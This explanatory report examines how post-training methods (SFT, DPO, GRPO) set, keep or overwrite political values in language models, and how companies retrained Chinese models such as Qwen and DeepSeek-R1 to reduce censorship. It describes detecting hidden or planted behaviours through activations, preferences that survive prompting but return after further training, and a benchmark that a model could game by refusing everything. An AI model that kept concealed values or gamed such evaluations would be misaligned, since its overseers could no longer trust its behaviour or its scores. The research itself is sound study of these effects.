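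Post-training can also change social values in ways that don't follow the maker's country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models to choose between a local custom and a personal preference. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India might wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. Compared with their base versions, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama (American) and Qwen (Chinese) chose the personal preference more often, while those of DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) chose the custom more often. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness favours the user's wishes while training for politeness favours custom, but they infer this from the companies' brief public descriptions of their training methods.

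### Sensitive topics inside Qwen

Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong because their scenarios had to work with any two countries. Their results therefore don't cover the subjects on which Chinese models most often refuse or repeat the official position. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked at such subjects by comparing the models' internal activations instead of their answers.

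Researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. This taught the base model to imitate the general effects of post-training, such as recognising a request and preparing to answer it. They then ran the retrained base model and the chat model on 518 groups of new prompts and measured how much the activations still differed. A large remaining difference on one group suggests that post-training changed how the model handles that group's subject in a way that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

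In Qwen, the group of politically sensitive questions about China ranked first of the 518 groups. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Post-training therefore does not produce the difference seen in Qwen in every model.

The signal was modest, at 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts (the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different scores). By comparison, behaviours that the researchers had planted in Qwen scored from about 7 to more than 200 on one of the two measures. A DeepSeek model showed only a faint version of the effect. A single Llama pair is also a limited control. Alibaba's post-training presumably contains far more material about China than Meta's, which alone might produce some difference. Haselhorst and colleagues say that comparing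 a base model with its chat version can't establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. Activations also don't show what the model would say.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different things. Waight and colleagues show that a government's media can influence a model through its training text, while Bladon and Bent show that one model's strong preference for China became measurable only after post-training. Both can be true of the same model, and Bladon and Bent's data provide some evidence that they are. All seven of their base models scored more favourably to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81 points. These shifts are mostly small, but if language made no difference, all seven would move the same way only 1.6% of the time, which makes this pattern statistically firmer than the six-of-seven result. Chinese training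 text could have produced the pattern by leaving a slight pro-China leaning in the base models. The translations could also have produced it, because another language model wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The chat versions didn't shift significantly more than their bases when the language changed (p = 0.66). Most likely, training text contributes a small leaning that depends on the language, and post-training can add a much larger one that also appears in English. Among Chinese models, this post-training effect is well supported only for Qwen. Haselhorst and colleagues also found their clearest signal in Qwen, so the two studies support each other on that model but provide little evidence about Chinese models in general.

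On left-right issues, the Olmo 3 results contradict the broader claim that political bias originates in post-training, because the base model already had a leaning. One possible explanation for the conflict is that English-language web text leans fairly consistently on welfare or the environment, but contains no consistent view on whether China or Canada is right about a border incident. Nobody has tested this by asking the same models both kinds of question.

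Olmo 3 also can't show which influence is stronger, because its original text and post-training examples pushed it in the same direction. To find out, researchers have to train a model towards values that oppose its existing ones, or give copies of one base model different values and compare the results.

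## Which training methods replace existing values, and which leave them in place?

SFT can replace a model's existing preference, even when the new examples are evenly balanced. DPO and GRPO, two forms of preference optimisation, usually preserve more of the old preference, and may preserve all of it if the new data don't clearly oppose it. This is partly because the methods reward different things.

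### What the formulas imply

**SFT** adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer and yₜ is the token at position t in that answer. The model is π, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability it gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Σₜ is the sum over all the tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least probable answers change the weights most.

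Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share q of the training examples give A. If the model gives A with probability p, its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. This formula doesn't include the model's original preference, so with balanced examples (q = 0.5), SFT pulls p towards 0.5 whether it started at 0.01 or 0.99.

**DPO**, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt:

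loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

The better answer is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses, often 0.1. The expression in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the model from the worse answer towards the better one.

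Now suppose that a share q of the pairs mark A as better and the rest mark B. The average loss is lowest when

new odds of A = old odds of A × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

The model's original odds still affect the result. If the pairs are balanced, q/(1 − q) is 1 and the best solution is to change nothing. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority for A multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This would raise a model that started with a 1% probability of A to only 37%, while a 70% majority would raise it to 98%. Real training stops before it reaches this ideal solution, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern.

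A larger β keeps the model nearer its starting point, as the general solution in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also shows.

**GRPO**, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), converts each answer's score r into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two good answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then raises the average of the following quantity over all answers and tokens:

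min( ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The ratio ρ compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard version of GRPO includes a KL penalty, but developers can switch it off by setting β to 0.

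Even without the penalty, GRPO has trouble changing a firm preference, because it trains only on answers the model produces. If a model answers A 1% of the time and B otherwise, only about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one A (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other groups all the answers are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about A. If the scores favour A half the time and B half the time, the updates also cancel out on average, whatever the model preferred at the start.

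Studies of other tasks fit this account. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO, tended to reach one of the solutions to a new task that was close to the original model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less than SFT did, and that SFT did less damage to other skills when its examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. SFT's tendency to overwrite may therefore come partly from training on examples that the model would rarely have written itself.

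### Ordinary preference data says little about values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' opinions through both stages of post-training. They began with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At intervals during training, the model answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

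The SFT runs used two popular datasets, neither designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of that change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability (+0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

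The datasets explain the difference fairly well. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were neutral because the assistant had declined to take part. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples supported the topic. A developer who picks one of these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions is also, probably without meaning to, choosing how opinionated the model will be.

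Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, using two standard datasets of paired answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tested three methods: DPO; PPO, an older method that trains a separate scoring model and penalises distance from the starting model; and SimPO, which is related to DPO but has no reference model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which fits DPO's effect on support for immigration (+0.02) but not SimPO's effect on support for action on climate change (+0.27). The SimPO change was larger than the shift Alpaca had produced in the Llama model on immigration.

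Still, most of the stances from SFT remained after DPO. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers, so if both decline to take a side on abortion, the pair gives the model no signal about which side to take.

To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one clearly supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained once with the supporting answers marked as better and once with the labels reversed.

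Change in the probability of the stance marked as better, for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, from Bhatia and colleagues:

| Topic | Stance marked as better | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
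| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO changed the model's stances a great deal when the data contained a real contrast. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans towards and only partly instils others. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but on abortion the model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

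The differences between methods are harder to interpret, because the training settings also differed. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. SimPO changed the model much less than DPO did, even though it has no reference model to keep it near its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a feature of SimPO's formula that weakens the training signal once the model favours the better answer strongly enough, but the lower learning rate could matter at least as much. They also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to its starting point, which is the reverse of what DPO's formula implies for a fully trained model.

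A Google DeepMind team found a similar difference between training stages in safety training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on safety tests, which the team had not expected. However, deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*.

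### Mixing opposing opinions in known proportions

The studies so far compare datasets that differ in many ways at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, changed only the balance of opinions in the data. (This is not the Liu group that tested requests for political help.) They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They mainly compared Democrats with Republicans, and repeated the comparison for groups defined by education and religion.

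The party comparison used 200 questions. Of these, 100 were rewritten in 25 ways each to make 2,500 training examples, and the other 100 were kept for testing. Eleven versions of the training set gave the Democratic answer in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order.

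The main measure is an agreement score:

agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of questions on which the model picks the Democrats' most common answer, and R is the number on which it picks the Republicans'. An agreement score of 0.5 means the model picks each party's answer equally often. If p is the Democratic share of the training examples, the amplification score is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

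A hypothetical model is trained on data in which 70% of the answers are Democratic. On 100 test questions, it picks the Democratic answer 81 times, the Republican answer 9 times and something else 10 times. Its agreement score is 81 / (81 + 9) = 0.90, and its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. Training has turned a 70–30 split in the data into a 90–10 split in the model's partisan answers. If the data had been 30% Democratic and the agreement score 0.10, the amplification would also be +0.20, but in the Republicans' favour.

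Amplification was common on questions that the training data covered. Llama's amplification on the party questions averaged 0.14 after SFT, 0.18 after SFT and DPO, and 0.11 after SFT and GRPO, but it almost vanished (0.002) when GRPO came after DPO. Mixing in five times as many general-knowledge examples didn't remove the amplification. On questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

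Some of this amplification probably comes from how the test records answers. SFT on a 60–40 mixture should teach a model to give the majority answer a probability of about 0.6. But the test records only the most probable option, so a model that had copied the mixture perfectly could still get the majority answer recorded every time. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification.

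Liu and colleagues argue that the test doesn't create the amplification, which remains when they compare the model's full set of probabilities with the survey results. This check is weaker than it seems, because on many questions the two parties' answers were similar overall. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose an option. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 exceeds the Democratic share and gets the maximum score of 1 on the alternative measure. So a model could reproduce a 60–40 mixture exactly and still appear to amplify it.

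### Removing a preference that is already there

Liu and colleagues next used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama whose political preferences ranged from entirely Republican (an agreement score of 0.00) to almost entirely Democratic (0.99). They then trained each version further on every mixture and looked for the point where it sided equally with both parties.

A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to balance, however extreme they had been, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. This follows from SFT's formula, which does not include the starting preference.

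DPO kept more of the old preference. A balanced mixture left the models close to where they began, again as the formula implies. The entirely Republican model became neutral when 70% of the preferred answers were Democratic, and became Democratic at 80%. The most Democratic model stayed Democratic when 60% of the preferred answers were Republican, but became Republican at 70%.

GRPO did not shift the entirely Republican model, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. It brought the most Democratic model to neutral but never made it Republican. This was probably because the models almost never produced the opposing answer, so GRPO had almost nothing to reward. The KL penalty can't explain the result, because Liu and colleagues had switched it off.

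Number of the eleven starting models that never reached balance under any mixture, from Liu and colleagues:

| Training after the first SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

DPO followed by GRPO produced the least amplification, but it also generally made old preferences hardest to remove. DPO tends to make a model very confident in one option. The eight answers that GRPO then samples are nearly all the same, so GRPO neither amplifies the new data nor corrects the old preference. A developer could easily mistake this lack of amplification for neutrality.

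In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues repeated the training from the makers' instruction-tuned versions instead of the base models, which is closer to what happens when a company retrains a released assistant. After SFT, the agreement scores from the two starting points differed by only 0.02 on average. They differed more after DPO and GRPO, which suggests that these methods left more of the makers' post-training in place.

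The learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO and GRPO. Developers often use a higher rate for SFT, so the comparison reflects common practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas. A DPO run with larger steps or more data might also have overcome the cases that resisted GRPO.

The other problem is that the models seem to have largely learned which option number to choose, rather than which opinion to hold. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the political result usually reversed too, so a model trained mostly on Democratic answers now tended to pick Republican ones. The comparison of methods may still be sound, because SFT replaced whatever the models had learned and DPO and GRPO often did not. But it would be much more convincing with free-form answers like those in *Value Drifts*.

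### Reversed preferences flip back more easily

Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to further training. Liu and colleagues tested this with 297 versions of Llama that had acquired their preferences in different ways. They tried to shift each version towards the other party's answers and measured the flip rate, the share of answers favouring the model's own party that switched to favouring the other.

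Some of these attempts changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore the question and output the opposing answer. Others changed the weights. One undid half of the weight changes from the last training stage, and another trained the model on 40 examples of the opposing side's answers to different questions.

Flip rates after two training stages, from Liu and colleagues:

| Preference after first stage → after last stage | Half of last stage undone | 40 opposing examples | Prompt says to give the opposing answer |
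|---|---|---|---|
| Republican → Republican | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Republican → Democratic | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Democratic → Republican | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Neutral → Democratic | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Neutral → Republican | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The most striking contrast is between 0.59 for models that had switched from Republican to Democratic and 0.00 for models that had been Republican throughout. However, the test partly guarantees this result. Undoing half of the last training stage naturally moves a switched model back, because that stage caused the switch. The same change can have little effect on a model that never switched, because both stages pushed it in the same direction.

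The 40 opposing examples are a fairer test because they train each model towards the other side. Among models that ended up Democratic, 37% of answers flipped if the model had started Republican and 26% if it had started Democratic. This modest gap widened to 83% against 28% after three training stages. In Qwen and OLMo, changed preferences also flipped more easily than preserved ones when the researchers altered the weights.

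When researchers undid half of the last training stage, more answers flipped if that stage had used DPO than if it had been a second round of SFT. Among models turned from Republican to Democratic, 94% of answers flipped with DPO and 38% with SFT. Among models turned from Democratic to Republican, the figures were closer, at 59% and 39%.

Models that had switched sides were very hard to talk out of their new answers through prompting, while models that had started out neutral changed their answers much more often. Someone who tests a retrained model only by arguing with it could therefore conclude that its new preference is secure, even though a little further training would bring back much of the old one.

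### Do models pull back towards their earliest training?

A broader theory is that post-training is always fragile because pretraining uses so much more data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model to two connected springs, one for pretraining data and one for post-training data, with the larger dataset having the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, the looser spring gives way first. The model then loses the effects of post-training and moves back towards its pretrained behaviour, which the paper calls elasticity.

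Their mathematical version treats a language model as a way to compress text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so the degree of compression shows how well the model fits each dataset. They consider what happens when a small new dataset joins a large one (pretraining) and a medium-sized one (post-training). The model's fit to both gets worse, but at different rates:

loss of fit to post-training data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

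where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the post-training data. If there is a million times more pretraining text, the model's fit to its post-training worsens about a million times as fast. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the three datasets as one pool, whereas developers train on them in sequence and the most recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests.

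The experiments provide some support. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during SFT, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Ji and colleagues take this to mean that returning to an earlier state is easier than moving away from it. It could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were simply easier to predict.

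In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained state.

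SFT's formula gives a simpler explanation for the fast start. Training on a larger number of safe answers lowers the probability a model gives to an unsafe one, so each unsafe example then changes the weights more. This would happen even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. It doesn't explain why the models with the most safety training ended up lowest, so that result is better evidence for elasticity.

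The experiments on political values only partly fit the theory. *Value Drifts* found that SFT set a model's stances quickly and that most of them lasted through tens of thousands of preference examples. But neutral answers on immigration became less common during training on UltraFeedback, by 0.10 to 0.17. This could be a partial return to the base model's behaviour, or the new dataset may have contained fewer refusals.

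The flip-back results of Liu and colleagues resemble elasticity, but the theory doesn't predict them. Their models returned towards an earlier stage of *post-training*, not towards pretraining, and each stage used the same number of examples, so the earlier one had no advantage in size. The models also couldn't have been returning to a political preference in the base model, since all three base models picked the first option on nearly every question. Later weight changes can evidently recover something left by an earlier preference, but in this case the amount of data used to train that preference doesn't explain the recovery.

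It is also unclear whether the problem gets worse in larger models. Ji and colleagues found that the initial fall got faster as Qwen models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also got faster in a small model as its pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Both results could be right, because Ji and colleagues trained models on the opposite of what they had learned, while the other study trained them on an unrelated subject.

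The two accounts imply different outcomes for a retrained Chinese model. Suppose a Western company removes the preference for China that appeared in Qwen 2.5 after post-training, and a customer then fine-tunes the model on something unrelated. If elasticity is right, the model should drift towards its nearly neutral base. If the pattern in Liu and colleagues' experiments holds more generally, the model is more likely to return towards Alibaba's post-trained version.

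## What happened when developers retrained Chinese models to answer political questions?

Since early 2025, several companies have published versions of Chinese models that they retrained to answer political questions more openly, and some report that unwanted answers almost disappeared. Most of these companies designed their own tests, and the tests count different things. One company found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave unwanted answers 22% of the time, and another found 87% for the same weights.

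Hobbyists had noticed earlier that retraining could have this effect. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, passed on one tester's results for Alibaba's Qwen 2. The model answered a question about Taiwan's political status by saying that Taiwan had never been a country, but when asked to talk about Taiwan in general, it described an entity that had governed itself since 1949. The tester found no clear trace of the original censorship in some retrained versions of Qwen 2 from Dolphin, a series that hobbyists use because its models refuse very few requests.

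### Two retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

The first prominent commercial attempt came in February 2025, when the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 censored topics. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In *R1 1776*, the description published with the weights, Perplexity presents the model as a source of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

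To test its retrained model, Perplexity collected more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models estimated how likely a model was to evade the question or give an overly sanitised answer. The test should catch deflections as well as refusals, but it doesn't check whether the new answers are accurate, which is the harder part of what Perplexity promised.

Microsoft soon retrained R1 as well, with far more data. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the training set had about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias, plus 110,000 examples meant to make the model safer. Another version of Microsoft's description adds that R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. This is surprising, since Microsoft was trying to remove R1's refusals. Microsoft must have got acceptable answers from it, perhaps by changing the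 instructions or discarding the refusals. If so, R1 already had much of the necessary knowledge, and the training mainly taught it to use that knowledge by default. However, Microsoft also wanted to fill gaps in the model's information, so R1 presumably lacked some of the knowledge it needed.

Microsoft tested its retrained model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that R1 blocked. The model answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776. (Microsoft's summary describes the model as "blocking" 99.3%, evidently a slip, because Microsoft defines the measure as the share of prompts unblocked.) Microsoft's model scored higher than R1 1776 on "satisfaction", a 0-to-4 rating of how relevant an answer is to the question. An answer can be relevant and still repeat the official Chinese account of Xinjiang, so neither measure shows how many state-aligned answers remained. Microsoft warns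 that the model may have kept some of the original's biases.

### Retrained Qwen models in 2026

Most later projects started from Qwen, and some tried to reduce slanted answers as well as refusals. LazarusAI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B* sets out the goals for a family of models by Eric Hartford, who also created Dolphin. He wanted less censorship, fewer refusals and less of the Chinese state's framing, without damaging the models' other abilities. LazarusAI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 27B* (2026), which describes a larger model published in March, adds that answers to sensitive questions should be "internationally contextualized". That goal is harder to test than a fall in refusals, because someone has to decide what the right international context is.

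Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies open-weight models for other organisations, uses further training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. It calls this behavioural unlearning, and reports that on its own test, the share of Qwen3.6 answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 89.8% to 2.8%. According to *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026), Hirundo found that an unmodified Qwen model, for example, denied that forced labour camps for Uyghurs existed and deflected questions about Tiananmen Square. These are different failures, and a single percentage can't show whether the treatment removed both equally well.

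The community news site anoni.net reports a similar result for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). On a 500-question test that Hirundo also built, the share of such answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

The same article covers a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B that Interpretic AI released on 31 October 2026. Interpretic used the 145 questions from Pan and Xu's study of refusals, asked them in Chinese, and used a judge model to classify each answer as censored or uncensored. On the 113 politically sensitive questions, the judge model classified 98 of the original model's answers as censored (86.7%), compared with 4 of the modified model's (3.5%).

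Using someone else's questions makes it harder to choose ones that favour the result. But Interpretic doesn't name the judge model or mention any human check of its grades. It describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit", with no paper or code. That could mean removing a refusal direction, but it could also mean other methods. Interpretic also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

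### How Nous Research made Arete-27B

The best-documented case is Arete-27B, which the AI company Nous Research released on 6 November 2026 with its training data and test. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), the company started from Qwen3.8-27B because it was the strongest model people could run on their own hardware, and because it often refused political questions, deflected them or gave the Chinese Communist Party's framing.

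*Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Nous then chose Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, as the teacher that would supply better answers. Using an open model avoided terms of service that restrict training on another model's outputs. Nous also considered Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model, but rejected it because of its uneven record on Chinese topics.

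The training data contain 34,878 prompts on seven topics, each with one answer from Inkling and one from Qwen. Nous accepted 29,236 of Inkling's answers and trained Qwen to imitate them. Qwen went through this set twice, for a total of 52.8 million tokens, or about 900 per answer each time. The training used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and could change every weight in the language part of the model.

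Nous could also have run DPO on this dataset, marking Inkling's answer to each prompt as better than Qwen's. That would have been a useful comparison, because *Value Drifts* found that DPO strongly changed models' stances when the paired answers took clearly different positions.

### How the test scores an answer

Nous wrote 803 test prompts in English. Each is tied to a source document, from which Nous took two to four facts that a good answer should contain. Park (2026) explains in *Arete-27B* that the documents include official translations of Chinese laws, independent news reports and research. Of the prompts, 564 ask for documented facts, 222 check whether the model accepts the official interpretation of a documented event, and 17 are worded to rule out an evasive answer.

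The judge model, xAI's Grok 4.7, grades each answer without being shown which model wrote it. It marks each required fact as stated, missed or contradicted. It separately checks whether the answer adopts the Chinese government's account as its own, and must quote any phrase that does. Nous calls these answers propaganda, and its definition is close to that of a state-aligned answer.

Suppose a prompt asks why a Hong Kong newspaper closed. This hypothetical example uses the real scoring rules. There are three required facts: police arrested the editor, police froze the paper's bank accounts, and the paper closed because it could no longer pay its staff. The official account is that the owners closed it for commercial reasons. A model answers: "Police froze the paper's accounts, and it closed because it couldn't pay its staff. The police action was necessary to restore order."

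This answer states two facts and misses the arrest. Missing exactly one fact earns 4 out of 5. The last sentence defends the government's conduct while the rest reports the facts, which scores 1 on a propaganda scale from 0 to 2. Any score above 0 counts towards the headline percentage. Small changes to the answer produce quite different results:

| Version of the answer | Fact score (0–5) | Propaganda score (0–2) |
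|---|---|---|
| As written above | 4 | 1 |
| Last sentence becomes "The government says the action was necessary" | 4 | 0 |
| Adds the arrest and drops the last sentence | 5 | 0 |
| Says instead that the owners closed the paper for commercial reasons | 0 | 2 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 |

The fourth version gets 0 for facts because contradicting one required fact cancels credit for the others. The refusal also gets 0 for facts but counts as free of propaganda. A model could therefore get a perfect propaganda score by refusing every question, so the two scores should be read together.

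The fact scale is also uneven, because no answer can score 3. That score is for an answer that states more facts than it misses, but no question requires more than four facts, so an incomplete answer that meets this standard misses only one and scores 4 instead. An average close to 3 therefore comes from a mixture of good answers and failures, and doesn't mean that a typical answer is three-fifths complete.

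### What changed in Arete's answers

Selected results from Nous Research:

| Model | Average fact score | Answers with any propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Nous ran Arete and Qwen at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most probable token each time, and the other models at 0.6, which allows some randomness. The temperature setting doesn't explain Arete's improvement over Qwen, because at 0.6 Arete scored 2.88 and Qwen 2.24, almost the same gain as at 0.

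State-aligned answers fell from about 177 of the 803 (22%) to about 7 (0.9%). The change was largest on freedom of expression, where Razzaq reports a fall from 60% to 1%. A judge that didn't know which model it was grading is unlikely to have produced a difference this large by mistake. Errors as large as those SpeechMap found when it changed its judge could easily reverse the order of Arete and Gemma, but they couldn't account for the overall fall in state-aligned answers.

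The factual improvement was much smaller. Qwen's answers scored 0 on 359 prompts, and Razzaq reports that Arete's still scored 0 on 216, or 27% of the test. Answers that scored above 0 averaged about 4.2 before retraining and 4.1 afterwards. Useful answers therefore didn't become more detailed, and all of the gain came from having fewer complete failures.

Arete gave only about seven state-aligned answers in total, so nearly all of the remaining 216 failures must be refusals, factual mistakes or answers that left out every required fact. Some may be remnants of Alibaba's training, but Gemma 4 31B, an American model from Google, had a lower average than Arete even though it produced almost no propaganda. The required facts come from particular laws and reports, and a model of this size may not have learned many of them. At the same temperature, Arete closed a little over a third of the gap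 between Qwen and its teacher.

GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, stated slightly more of the facts than Arete did but adopted the government's account in 15% of its answers. Teaching a model what happened is evidently a separate problem from training it not to defend what happened, and Nous mostly solved the second.

Interpretic's starting figure for the same Qwen model was 87%, much higher than Nous's 22%, because the two companies ran different tests. Interpretic asked its questions in Chinese and counted censored answers, while Nous asked a different set of questions in English and used a propaganda measure that doesn't count refusals. The starting figures therefore can't be compared directly, and neither can the 3.5% and 0.9% that remained after each company's changes.

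### Is the political training only a thin layer?

These results might suggest that a Chinese model's political behaviour is a thin layer over an otherwise ordinary model. Arete's training used only 52.8 million tokens, while the base model of Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many.

Changing the behaviour took little data, but that doesn't show that the original training was shallow. SFT can overturn even strong preferences with little data, as it did in the experiments with Democratic and Republican survey answers. It would probably give a similar result whether Alibaba had trained Qwen's political answers lightly or heavily.

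A weaker method was much less successful on the same model. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes a hobbyist's attempt to retrain Qwen3.8-27B using DPO on 492 pairs of answers, with a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning. The test had 18 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. An answer passed if it contained at least one required fact and none of a list of whitewashing phrases. The original model passed 10 questions and the retrained model passed 12. Both versions failed six questions every time, most of them about Tiananmen. On Tiananmen, the retrained model refused in exactly the same words as the original.

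The same data produced a score of 18 out of 18 on the previous generation, Qwen3.6. *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA*, which describes an adapter trained on that generation, reports that none of the test questions appeared in the training data, so memorised answers probably don't explain the better result. Alibaba may have trained the newer model harder on a few subjects. DPO multiplies a model's existing odds, so training that reverses a weaker refusal could leave an almost certain one in place.

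The newer model's results also depended on wording. It passed leading questions about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and the camps in Xinjiang, but failed neutrally worded versions of both. The hobbyist concluded that the model was reacting to phrasing rather than reasoning about the topic. A simpler possible explanation is that the leading questions contained some of the words that the automatic scorer looks for.

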